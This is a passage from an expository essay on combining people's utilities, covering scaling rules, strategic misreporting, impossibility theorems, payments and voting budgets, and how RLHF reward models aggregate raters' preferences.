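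The main experiment used 18 scenarios in which the product and sum rules led to different choices, with 216 answers in each of four conditions. Without charts, 54% of the answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. With charts, 67–76% matched the product and 11–18% matched the sum. One chart made the proposal with the highest sum look largest, but people who saw only that chart still preferred the product.

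Participants found the bare numbers difficult. Without charts, only 42% chose the proposal that both rules recommended, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The researchers had screened people with a chart-reading test, which about a fifth passed, and all participants lived in the United States.

These people disliked very unequal gains, but the results don't show that they reject adding up utilities. Multiplying gains amounts to adding their logarithms, so someone who thinks each extra dollar matters less than the last could add up utilities and give the same answers. Moore and colleagues also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the product wherever the two methods gave different answers, but for two moderate penalty sizes the methods agreed in every scenario tested.

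The study also did not test the distinctive feature of Nash's rule, that it works without a common unit, because every group's gains were measured in the same unit, whether dollars, days or years. A better test would give each group's benefits on a different scale and check whether people's choices stayed the same when one scale was doubled.

Moore and colleagues gave five language models the same scenarios, with written descriptions of the calculations instead of the charts. GPT-4's answers favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people's did. But in the main scenarios where the rules agreed, GPT-4 picked the recommended proposal more often than chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product. It could usually find the largest sum or product when asked to, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. Claude 3 Opus performed similarly, and the smaller models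 were closer to chance. All five models date from early 2024 or before, so these results are a poor guide to how current models would choose.

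## Exaggerated reports and altered option lists

So far Ana's and Ben's numbers have been true and the list of options has been fixed. In practice a planner usually has to ask people for their utilities, and anyone who knows how she will scale the answers can misreport theirs to get an outcome they prefer. People can also gain by changing which options are on the list.

Scaling does stop people from gaining an advantage by multiplying or dividing all their numbers. If the planner added up raw numbers, Ben could double all of his, and C would beat A by 20 to 12. Ana could then multiply hers by a hundred. Under maximin, people gain by shrinking their numbers instead, because that rule favours whoever looks worst off. It picks D if both are honest, but A if Ana divides all her numbers by ten. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, counts protection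 against this kind of manipulation among the reasons for normalising utilities. Range and variance scaling both cancel any multiplication or shift that a person applies to all their numbers, but people can still change the relative sizes of the gaps between their numbers.

### Two profitable lies

Under range scaling, A wins if everyone reports honestly, and it is worth 1 to Ben. Suppose he instead reports 0, 0, 10 and 10 for the four options. His highest and lowest numbers haven't changed, so w is still 1, but D now scores 1 on his scale instead of 0.6. D's total is 1.2 and the other options total 1 each, so D wins, which is worth 6 to Ben.

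With honest reports, D could not have won at any value of w, because some lotteries between A and C are better than D for both people.

Ana can respond by reporting 10, 10, 0 and 0, which makes all four options tie. If the planner breaks the tie at random, neither person can do better by changing their own report. But the planner now knows only which options each person likes, not that D was worth 6 to Ben and 2 to Ana.

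A different lie works under variance scaling. With honest reports, the winner is C, Ana's worst option. If she instead reports 10, 5, 0 and 5 for A, B, C and D, she moves B and D to the middle of her scale, where they add nothing to her variance, and her standard deviation falls from 4.56 to 3.54. The gap between A and C on her scale grows from 2.2 standard deviations to 2.8, while Ben's stays at 2.2, so A wins. Hiding how much she likes B doesn't hurt her, because B had no chance of winning.

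| Scaling | Ana reports | Ben reports | Winner | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The truth | The truth | A | 10 | 1 |
| Range | The truth | 0, 0, 10, 10 | D | 2 | 6 |
| Range | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | Four-way tie | 5.5 on average | 4.25 on average |
| Variance | The truth | The truth | C | 0 | 10 |
| Variance | 10, 5, 0, 5 | The truth | A | 10 | 1 |
| Variance | 10, 5, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | D | 2 | 6 |

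### Why variance scaling has a reputation for honesty

Variance scaling's supporters recommend it partly because it encourages honesty. This is compatible with Ana's lie because their argument is about someone who has little influence and doesn't know what other people will report.

Suppose Ana is one of many people. Let u(x) be her true utility for an option x and r(x) the scaled number she reports for it. As in the argument about voting power, her chance of changing the winner from y to x is proportional to r(x) − r(y). When this happens, she gains u(x) − u(y). If every pair of options is equally likely to be at stake, her expected gain is proportional to

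the sum over all pairs of [r(x) − r(y)] × [u(x) − u(y)].

This sum is proportional to the covariance between her report and her true utility, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. So she should send the report that has the highest covariance with her true utility among those the scaling allows.

Under range scaling, every report lies between 0 and 1. The covariance is the average of r(x) × [u(x) − her mean utility]. Each option contributes separately, so she maximizes it by giving 1 to every option above her mean and 0 to every option below it. On a 0-to-10 scale, Ben, whose mean is 4.25, would report 0, 0, 10, 10, and Ana, whose mean is 5.5, would report 10, 10, 0, 0.

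Under variance scaling, every report has a standard deviation of 1, so the covariance between a person's report and her true utility is their correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of her true utility. She can't change that standard deviation by misreporting, and the correlation reaches its maximum of 1 when she tells the truth.

If Ben reports 0, 0, 10 and 10 instead of the truth, his expected gain rises by about 16% under range scaling and falls by about 7% under variance scaling. Ana's report of 10, 5, 0 and 5 would lower her expected gain by about 22%. That report worked against Ben because she knew that only A and C were in contention.

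Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for variance scaling in 2013. Supporters often summarise its condition for honesty as everyone having the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is. The calculation above shows that shared beliefs aren't enough, because Ana and Ben could both believe that the contest is between A and C, and Ana would still gain by lying. The weights the planner gives the options when she calculates the variance also have to match those beliefs. If the planner put all the weight on A and C, Ana would have no reason to lie, but she and Ben would always tie.

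*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* suggests that a planner can use one set of probabilities for everyone. But she can't make Ana and Ben believe those probabilities, and someone with different beliefs may have a reason to misreport.

Jameson Quinn, who studies voting methods, has reportedly objected that voters' beliefs about the result differ widely, and that variance scaling encourages a particularly harmful kind of strategic voting. He would also judge a voting method mainly by the quality of its outcomes, not by whether people report honestly.

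For example, exaggerated reports can hurt a popular compromise. Suppose half of the voters value A at 10, the compromise at 9 and C at 0, while the other half value A at 0, the compromise at 9 and C at 10. Everyone expects a close contest between A and C. Under variance scaling, reporting the true 9 for the compromise reduces the gap between A and C from 2.45 standard deviations to 2.22. If all voters report 5 instead to increase their influence on that contest, the three options tie. Under range scaling, A and C are already at the ends of everyone's scale, so a high score for the compromise doesn't reduce anyone's influence on the contest. The compromise wins whether voters report 9 or round it up to 10.

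### Overstatement in large electorates

Ben's all-or-nothing report would be a valid ballot in approval voting, where voters either approve of an option or don't, and the option with the most approvals wins. Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, explain why range voting and approval voting should lead to the same results in large elections. They call a ballot extremal if it is not equivalent to abstaining and isn't a mixture of other available ballots. Ben's honest ballot of 1, 0, 10 and 6 is a mixture:

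- 10% of the ballot 10, 0, 10, 10
- 50% of the ballot 0, 0, 10, 10
- 40% of the ballot 0, 0, 10, 0

The only ballots that can't be split this way are those made up of zeros and tens, which are also the ballots of approval voting. Nuñez and Laslier prove that if two rules that add up scores have the same extremal ballots, strategic voters will treat them as equivalent in a large election. So letting voters give scores between 0 and 10 adds nothing in such an election if all of them are strategic.

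The result may not hold for small groups. In an earlier working paper, *Overstating*, Nuñez and Laslier (2010) find that voters in small electorates no longer need to exaggerate. Both results describe how perfectly strategic voters would behave, not how many real voters exaggerate. Some people probably report honestly because it is simpler or because they think they should, but under range scaling they lose influence to strategic voters.

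### Altering the list of options

Ben can also benefit without lying. Suppose he proposes a fifth option, E, worth −10 to Ana and 0 to him. Both of them prefer A to E, but adding E doubles the width of Ana's range, so w falls to 0.5 under range scaling.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

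C wins, so Ben gets 10 instead of 1. Ana can respond by proposing an option worth 0 to her and −10 to Ben, which returns w to 1, and A wins again. Each of them therefore has a reason to keep proposing options the other would hate.

Gonczarowski and Segev's method excludes both of these new options because it sets the scale using only undominated ones. But it wouldn't exclude an option worth −10 to Ana and 10.1 to Ben. Ben would have a genuine reason to propose that option, and it would reduce Ana's weight even though it wouldn't win.

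Variance scaling doesn't solve this problem, since adding E lowers w from 0.883 to 0.536. Adding a copy of an existing option can also change the result. Suppose Ana proposes a second version of C, Ben's favourite, that differs only in the colour of the signs. Ben's standard deviation rises from 4.02 to 4.27, while Ana's rises only from 4.56 to 4.63. This raises w to 0.922, so A wins instead of C. A measure over options avoids this only if the planner can say which differences matter, and people will argue about that.

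### Why no scaling makes honesty safe for everyone

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when there are at least three possible winners, any rule that leaves nothing to chance and never rewards lying is a dictatorship. One might hope to do better by letting the rule use lotteries and people's cardinal utilities. Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished paper of 1980 that this barely helps. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a simpler proof. They assume at least three options, a single favourite for each person, and two conditions on the rule:

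- Nobody can ever raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever their utilities are and whatever the others report.
- If everyone has the same favourite, the rule chooses it for certain.

The only rules that meet both conditions are random dictatorships, which pick one person at random, with chances fixed in advance, and choose that person's favourite option. Under these rules, how strongly Ana and Ben say they feel has no effect on the choice.

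The proof starts with two people, Ana and Ben. Ana's favourite is A. Ben's favourite is C, with A a very close second. Ben could get A for certain by claiming that it was his favourite, so an honest report must be worth at least as much to him as A. As the gap between C and A on his scale shrinks towards zero, the chance that any other option is chosen must shrink towards zero too. The split of the remaining probability between A and C can't depend on the rest of Ana's report, because she would always send the report that gave A the larger share.

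Dutta and colleagues then show that this division must be the same for every pair of options, and that only the two favourites can win. They extend the result to larger groups by treating two people as one. John Hegeman found a mistake in one step of the proof, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) published a correction.

The theorem assumes that people have no ties, so it doesn't strictly apply to Ana, who has two favourites. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), Hylland and Nandeibam found that when people may have ties, the only reasonable honest rules are weak random dictatorships, in which one of the drawn person's favourites always wins. The theorem also assumes that a person's utilities for two options can be as close as we like. If any two different utilities must differ by some minimum amount, other honest rules exist, but they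 approach random dictatorships as the minimum shrinks.

This is consistent with the covariance argument, because Hylland required honest reporting to be best against every possible set of reports. Under variance scaling, it is best only on average, and only for someone with the right beliefs.

Random dictatorship works fairly well for Ana and Ben, since each can expect about half of what they want. But it can be terrible for large groups. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who all have different favourites but the same second choice, which a random dictator would never choose. If everyone thinks this second choice is 99% as good as their favourite and every other option is worthless, choosing it would give everyone a utility of 0.99, while random dictatorship would give each person an expected utility of 0.001.

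### How close an honest rule can get

We can escape Hylland's conclusion by giving up the condition about shared favourites. A rule can then learn how strongly people feel, at the cost of sometimes choosing a bad option. One example is the quadratic lottery, which Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed. It draws one person at random and asks for their zero-one utility for the middle one of three options. If they report α, the chances are:

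- (4 − α²)/6 for their best option
- (1 + 2α)/6 for the middle option
- (1 − α)²/6 for their worst option

Suppose the options are A, C and D, and the rule draws Ben. His true α for D is 5/9, or about 0.56. His expected utility is 0.811 if he reports it, 0.759 if he claims that D is worthless, and 0.778 if he claims that D is as good as C. Reporting a higher α makes his worst option less likely, but also takes probability away from his best. The formula balances these effects so that he always does best by reporting his true α. But his favourite never has more than a two-thirds chance of being chosen, even if everyone else wants it too.

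Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, measure how much rules like this lose. They score each honest rule by the share of the highest possible zero-one total that it is sure to achieve on average, even in the worst case. With two options, a majority vote scores 1. With three options and many voters, they found:

| Honest rule for three options | Guaranteed share of the highest total |
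|---|---|
| Choose an option at random | One third |
| Draw a person and choose their favourite | About one half |
| Best rule that uses only people's rankings | Between 0.616 and 0.641 |
| A mixture of the quadratic lottery and drawing a person | More than 0.660 |

So information about how strongly people feel helps a little, even when the rule has to keep people honest. With more options, the guarantees become very weak. For m options, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen give a rule that guarantees 0.37/m^(3/4) of the highest total, or about 0.04% for 10,000 options. The rule usually picks an option at random and otherwise picks one of a random person's top √m options. They also prove that, with enough voters, no rule that keeps people honest and uses only rankings can guarantee a share that shrinks more slowly than 1/m^(2/3), and that no rule of any kind that keeps people honest can guarantee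 94%.

These are worst cases, and typical results could be much better. They also assume that a planner should maximise the zero-one total, which is doubtful for the reasons Sen gave. But Aziz shows that such guarantees are meaningful even to those who reject comparisons of utility between people. If a rule achieves at least half of the highest zero-one total, no alternative could give everyone more than twice the utility they get from the rule's choice, measured from their worst option. This remains true however we rescale each person's numbers.

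### Three remedies

One remedy for altered option lists is to scale over every option that could arise, as Peitler and Schlag recommend for public policy. Ben then gains nothing by proposing E, because the scale already includes it. But this lets people gain more by exaggerating. When the scale covers only the four options, A and C are at the two ends of Ana's scale, so she can't exaggerate the gap between them. If her range over every possible option is 500 units, the honest gap is 0.02, and she could multiply her influence by 50 by claiming that A is the best thing that could happen and C the worst. A planner would probably disbelieve that claim if the choice were about a bus route, but might not notice a fivefold exaggeration.

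Payments discourage lying more reliably. Suppose the planner asks Ana and Ben how many dollars the choice between A and C is worth to them, and anyone whose answer changes the result must pay the amount the other person loses. Ana truthfully says $3,000 and Ben truthfully says $450, so A wins and Ana pays $450. If she says $5,000, she still pays $450. Ben could win by claiming more than $3,000, but he would then have to pay $3,000 for something worth $450 to him.

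Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that rules of this type choose the option with the highest total exactly, but only by expressing everyone's utility in dollars. This sets w to 6 and favours whoever has more money.

The planner can correct for this with distributional weights, as long as they depend on something people can't easily misreport, such as tax records. With an elasticity of 1.3, C wins, and Ben pays about $370, which has the same weight as Ana's $3,000. Ana and Ben both still do best by reporting truthfully. But the planner can't use Ben's payment to compensate Ana for the loss she reports, since Ana would then have a reason to exaggerate it. The planner also has to choose the elasticity, and can't learn from people's answers whether it is right.

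If payments are unacceptable, the planner can give everyone a limited budget of votes. In a simple version, each person has one ordinary vote on each of several yes-or-no proposals, plus a bonus vote to use on whichever proposal matters most to them. Economists have identified plausible conditions under which this does better on average than majority voting.

Quadratic voting is a more elaborate version, in which casting v votes on a proposal uses v² credits. Suppose Ana has 49 credits and three proposals matter to her in the ratio 6 to 3 to 2. If each vote used one credit, she would spend everything on the first proposal. Under quadratic voting, each additional vote on a proposal uses more credits than the last, so she does best to cast 6, 3 and 2 votes, which use 36, 9 and 4 credits.

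Fixing the sum of the squares is much like fixing the variance, and it has the same weakness. Ana's votes reflect how much she cares only if she thinks all three proposals are equally likely to be close. If she thinks the second is twice as likely to be close as each of the others, she will buy as many votes on it as on the first.

Budgets also don't show whether the proposals matter more to Ana than to Ben, since both start with the same number of credits. *equality of power and fair public decision making* argues that without payments it is generally impossible to find out the scale of people's utilities, and proposes letting each person cause the same total loss to everyone else. To measure that loss, it scales utilities so that a little more power would be worth the same to everybody.

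### Changing what one wants

Suppose a planner could read Ana's and Ben's true utilities directly. Ben couldn't lie, but he could still gain by acquiring the preferences he had pretended to have. If he learned to like D as much as C, range scaling would choose D instead of A. D was worth 6 to him before the change and would be worth 10 after it, while A is worth 1 to him either way. Under range scaling, people gain influence by coming to see every option as either wonderful or terrible.

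Ana also has an incentive in the other direction, because with E on the list she could double her weight by learning not to dread E. But this may be hard, and it would be unfair for her influence over A and C to depend on whether she can do it.

More worryingly, scaling can penalise people for caring about each other. Suppose Ana comes to care about Ben as much as she cares about herself, and adds his utilities to her own. Her utilities for A, B, C and D are now 11, 10, 10 and 8. They span only 3 units, so range scaling magnifies the small differences between them. C now wins with a total of 1.67 to A's 1.1, although Ana still prefers A. She would have got A if she had reported her old selfish preferences, so even an altruist can have a reason to hide her altruism.

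The planner could ask people to report only their own interests, not their concern for others. That would restore Ana's earlier influence, but it would ignore preferences she sincerely holds. The planner could also scale people's utilities as they were at some earlier date. This removes the reward for changing one's preferences after that date, but people who foresaw the decision could have changed theirs before then.

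## Pooling many people's ratings to train AI models

Companies that train chatbots face the planner's problem too, because they must combine judgements from many people who want different things. In one standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The company fits a reward model that scores each answer, so that the scores predict these choices. It then trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores, while limiting how much its writing changes.

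### Noise as the unit of reward

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

probability of choosing x over y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(reward of y − reward of x)).

If the two rewards are equal, a rater picks each answer half the time. Solving the formula for the gap in reward gives the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose Ana picks x over y 90% of the time. Her odds are 9 to 1, so her gap is 2.20 in favor of x. If Ben picks y over x 60% of the time, his odds are 3 to 2 and his gap is 0.41 in favor of y. Adding the two puts x ahead by 1.79.

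Neither gap measures how much Ana or Ben cares. Suppose x and y are answers about a medicine, and y is safer for someone with Ben's heart condition. Ben may have far more at stake than Ana, but he picks y only 60% of the time because he can't easily tell which answer is safer. Ana reliably picks x because it is shorter, which is easy to see. Each person's reward is measured in units of the noise in their choices, much like Edgeworth's just noticeable differences. Adding the gaps therefore assumes that people who choose more consistently have proportionately more at stake.

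More data from each rater would not fix this. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that multiplying a person's rewards and the noise in her choices by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Suppose a third rater, Cleo, picks x over y 60% of the time. She may care 5.4 times less than Ana, or she may care just as much and choose 5.4 times as noisily. Her choices fit both explanations equally well. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a model of the second kind, in which the noise reflects a rater's expertise.

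Some evidence also suggests that the formula misses how strongly people feel. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) found that the formula poorly predicted ratings that people gave directly.

### Pooled choices as a Borda count

A reward model is usually trained on everyone's choices pooled together, without any record of who made which. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters have different aims, the fitted rewards rank the answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This result assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common.

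If our four options are answers, and Ana and Ben always choose what they prefer, each answer gets one point for every answer it beats and half a point for a tie:

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A wins. If one of Ana's units is worth half of one of Ben's, C has the highest total utility, with 10 to A's 6, but the Borda count still picks A. The Borda count's result also depends on which answers are on the list. If we remove B, the other three tie with two points each.

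Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is the average of its percentiles in the raters' own rankings. Pooling therefore normalizes people's utilities by spacing each rater's answers evenly from worst to best, regardless of the real gaps between them. The people involved may never have decided that this was a fair way to compare people.

The main example is a chatbot that advises high school students about college. Suppose 80% of the students come from richer families and find information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, slightly annoying. Each of them loses one unit by seeing it, while each of the other 20% gains ten. Among 100 students, the information does 200 units of good and 80 of harm. But 80% of the choices favour leaving it out, so the fitted reward is 1.39 higher for answers without it.

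Pooling ranks answers by average utility if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same effect as giving less weight to raters who are sure of their preferences. Ana chooses x 90% of the time, and Ben chooses y 60% of the time. When their choices are pooled, x wins 65% of the time, so the fitted gap is 0.62, while the average of their separate gaps is 0.90. The pooled gap is smaller because Ana can't choose x more than 100% of the time, however strongly she prefers it.

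In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit and the other 30% prefer the alternative by M units. People choose the first option between 51% and 53% of the time whenever M is 3 or more, so the pooled reward is higher for it even if M is a million.

Their remedy, the sign estimator, fits the model by counting only whether it predicts each choice correctly. It recovers the ranking by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetrical. In a test with simulated raters based on real users, it reduced disagreement with the true average preferences from 12% to 8%. But it would not help in the 70/30 example, where the differences are lopsided and most choices really do favour the first option. Aouad and colleagues also assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so they are averaging utilities measured in units of noise. They cite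 Harsanyi's theorem to defend this average, but the theorem does not determine w.

### Giving every rater the same scale

Some projects collect ratings, on a scale such as 1 to 5, instead of choices. As with happiness scales, raters differ in how harsh they are and how much of the scale they use, so researchers often standardize each rater's scores, which is variance scaling. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) gives the usual reason, which is that when scores measure the severity of errors, harsh raters give larger numbers and dominate the average. This is undesirable if we trust all raters equally. *QoNext* (2025) standardized 15,768 ratings of AI systems from more than 70 people in this way.

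Range scaling is less suited to ratings because if nearly everyone uses both 1 and 5, their ranges are already equal and the scaling changes nothing. *ReasonEdit* (2026) also rejects variance scaling, because ratings from 1 to 5 take only a few values and don't follow a bell curve. It replaces each rating with its percentile among that rater's scores. Like the Borda count, this discards the size of the gaps between ratings.

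The choice between the menu and the setting also arises when combining reward models. *DARC* (2026) combines several reward models that use different scales, and standardizes each one over the candidate answers to a single prompt. Adding a terrible answer can then change how much each model counts.

Standardizing also assumes that raters saw equally good answers. Suppose one rater sees four good answers and gives them 7, 8, 8 and 9, while another sees four poor ones and gives them 1, 2, 2 and 3. Standardizing makes their scores identical, so the best poor answer looks as good as the best good one. Assigning answers at random, as the QoNext researchers did, makes such a mismatch unlikely when each rater scores many answers. *PEBS* (2026) estimates a shift and a stretch for each rater, much as Benjamin and colleagues did for happiness scales, but pulls the estimates towards the group's average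 so that a few odd ratings don't lead to a drastic correction.

Most tests of these corrections measure whether they help recover a right answer. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), experts compared possible answers to questions about mental healthcare. When the model included a shift and a stretch for each expert, the answer that the question's author had intended always ranked in the top three. Without them, it sometimes ranked last of the five. The researchers acknowledge that this measure isn't ideal.

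This is modest evidence that correcting for individual habits reduces error when raters are trying to judge the same thing. It has little bearing on raters who want different things. If Ana gives nearly everything a 4 because she would be happy with any of the answers, standardizing her ratings makes her few small differences count as much as anyone else's. Sen raised this objection to zero-one scaling.

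Another approach is to ask people how much better the chosen answer is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplies the penalty for predicting a choice wrongly by the margin the rater stated, so a margin of 3 counts three times as much as a margin of 1. The paper's reason is that people make more mistakes when their preference is slight. This lets strength of preference affect the result, but it relies on people meaning the same thing by a 3.

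### Distortion

If choices or rankings can't identify the option with the highest total utility, we can still measure how much utility a method might lose. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable total to the total it achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest total, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half.

Suppose 51 of 100 people prefer x to y, so a majority vote chooses x. If the 51 barely care and the other 49 care enormously, the loss in total utility has no limit. To bound the loss, researchers often assume that each person's utilities are never negative and add up to 1 over all the options. In the worst case, the 51 value both options at almost exactly 0.5, while the 49 value y at 1 and x at 0. The totals are about 25.5 for x and 74.5 for y, so the distortion (the highest total divided by the chosen option's total)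 is about 2.9. If we instead give each person's preferred option 1 and the other option 0, x gets 51 and y gets 49, and the majority vote chooses the option with the higher total.

So the measured loss depends on an assumption about how people's utilities compare. Aziz notes that many distortion bounds depend on normalized utilities, and calls the wish for reasonable bounds a "somewhat 'self-serving'" reason to assume normalization. He also mentions a better reason, that having each person spread a utility of 1 over the options is like giving everyone one vote. If everyone's worst option is worth 0, as it is for Ana and Ben, making each person's utilities add up to 1 is the same as mean-min scaling, so C wins.

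Even with normalized utilities, the worst-case loss grows with the number of options, which makes the classic bounds useless for a chatbot that could write an enormous number of answers. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) avoids this by assuming that a person's utility for an answer depends on how well the answer's features match what she cares about. Its bounds depend on the number of features instead, and adding duplicate answers doesn't change them.

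Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, take another route. They assume only that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same noise. A number β describes how reliably people choose. If someone picks her best conceivable answer over her worst 99% of the time, β is 4.60. The paper's results are theorems, not measurements of real raters. For this value of β, they give the following distortions:

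| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method that sees one comparison per person | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | 2.34 |
| RLHF, free to choose any answer | More than 2.34, at most 5.50 |
| RLHF, kept close to the original chatbot | Grows exponentially with β |

Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in more than half of comparisons. If Ana and Ben always choose the answer they prefer, this rule excludes only answer B, because voting can settle little between two people who disagree.

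We can see where the 2.34 comes from with numbers close to those in the proof. Suppose 18.7% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 81.3% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority picks it 99% of the time and the majority picks it 38.7% of the time. The special answer therefore wins half of its comparisons, as every other answer does. No method can identify it from the comparisons, although its average utility is about 0.187 and that of every other answer is about 0.081, a ratio of 2.3.

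The exponential result for RLHF worried people because RLHF is widely used. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the result to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the original chatbot tends to write. They find that when the two match, a version of RLHF with capped rewards has a distortion proportional to β, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. Developers can presumably reduce the mismatch by having raters compare the chatbot's own answers.

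These bounds still compare utility between people. Gölz and colleagues replace an assumption about what each person's utilities add up to with one about noise in people's choices. With a β of 4.60, someone who picks x 60% of the time gains 0.09 from it, and someone who picks it 90% of the time gains 0.48.

### Keeping groups apart

A developer can sort raters into groups, fit a reward model for each, and train the chatbot to maximise the lowest reward that any group gets, rather than the average across everyone. Gölz and colleagues cite several methods of this type, including MaxMin-RLHF. Like Rawls's maximin principle, these methods need reward levels that can be compared between groups, but raters' choices between answers show only the differences in reward between those answers. The developer therefore has to choose a zero for each group, such as the average reward of the original chatbot's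 answers. This zero then works like the baseline in a bargaining problem.

Siththaranjan and colleagues protect minority views without sorting raters into groups. Their method predicts a range of scores for each answer and judges the answer by a score near the bottom of that range. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the most cautious version of their method. That version was 66% accurate in judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the standard model. Judging an answer by its lowest scores also requires that the levels of different people's scores be comparable.

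Keeping groups separate doesn't remove the problem of noise either. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes a test of a method that keeps groups' preferences separate, using 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters. Raters who liked concise answers and raters who liked detailed ones were 85% consistent, while a third group, who liked technical answers, was 80% consistent. If these are the chances of picking the answer the group prefers, the reward gaps are 1.73 and 1.39. Adding the groups' rewards would then give the third group's preferences a fifth less weight because the simulation made its raters less consistent.

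Chatbots with user accounts can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving people different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one system for many overlapping groups, using one comparison from each user. The system keeps a mixture of answers for every group, and a user who belongs to several groups gets a blend of those groups' mixtures. The researchers judge each group's result against the best single mixture for that group.

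They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and on ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" that an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave while playing sixteen different personas. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group fared worst:

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise training | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone at once | 1.28 | 1.36 |
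| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, training on everyone's ratings at once raised average welfare but left some groups worse off than a random choice would have. Random choice did badly in the other study partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. Brodkey and colleagues picked the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a tenth of the data, so the gains might be smaller for other groups.

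Like the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, their measure needs no common unit between groups, because it is a ratio that stays the same if we double all of a group's utilities. But the ratio depends on where zero is set. Within each group, the researchers also still treat everyone's rescaled ratings as utilities in the same unit.

This kind of personalisation can't help when an assistant has to give several people the same reply, as in a group chat. If Ana and Ben are both in the chat, the assistant needs something like w to choose between A and C.

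### Raters who misreport

Because pooling amounts to a Borda count, raters can also sometimes gain by lying. If everyone chooses honestly, A wins with 3.5 points, an outcome worth 1 to Ben. Suppose Ben misreports one of the six possible comparisons, always picking D over C although he prefers C. D then wins with 4 points, an outcome worth 6 to him. One rater's lie rarely matters in a large pool, but a coordinated group could change the result in the same way.

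Raters can also exaggerate their preferences by choosing more consistently. If a developer fits a separate reward model for each rater, and Ana picks x 99% of the time instead of 90%, her reward gap grows from 2.20 to 4.60. This is a milder version of the all-or-nothing reports that range scaling encourages.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as safe if no rater can expect a chatbot she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other raters do. A weaker version allows a small gain from lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a method that meets the strict standard, which fits Hylland's theorem. It also describes an approximate method, Median-of-MLEs. As the name suggests, this method takes a median of fitted models instead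 of fitting one model to the pooled choices. If three raters' estimated gaps between x and y are 1, 2 and 4, the median is 2, and the third rater can't raise it by claiming a gap of 40.

Taking a median still requires comparing utility between people. If the first rater's choices were a quarter as noisy, her gap and the median would both be 4, even if she cared no more than before.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adds payments to comparisons, using the rule that people pay for the loss they cause others. In its model, each person's choices reveal only her preferences multiplied by an unknown noise factor, and the paper argues that the method keeps its properties as long as people are somewhat rational. The payments could also reveal the noise, because the model applies the same factor to money. If Ana prefers x to y but is indifferent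 when y comes with $10, the gap is worth $10 to her however noisily she chooses. A planner could then measure her gap and Ben's in dollars, but adding them would again favour whichever of them was richer.
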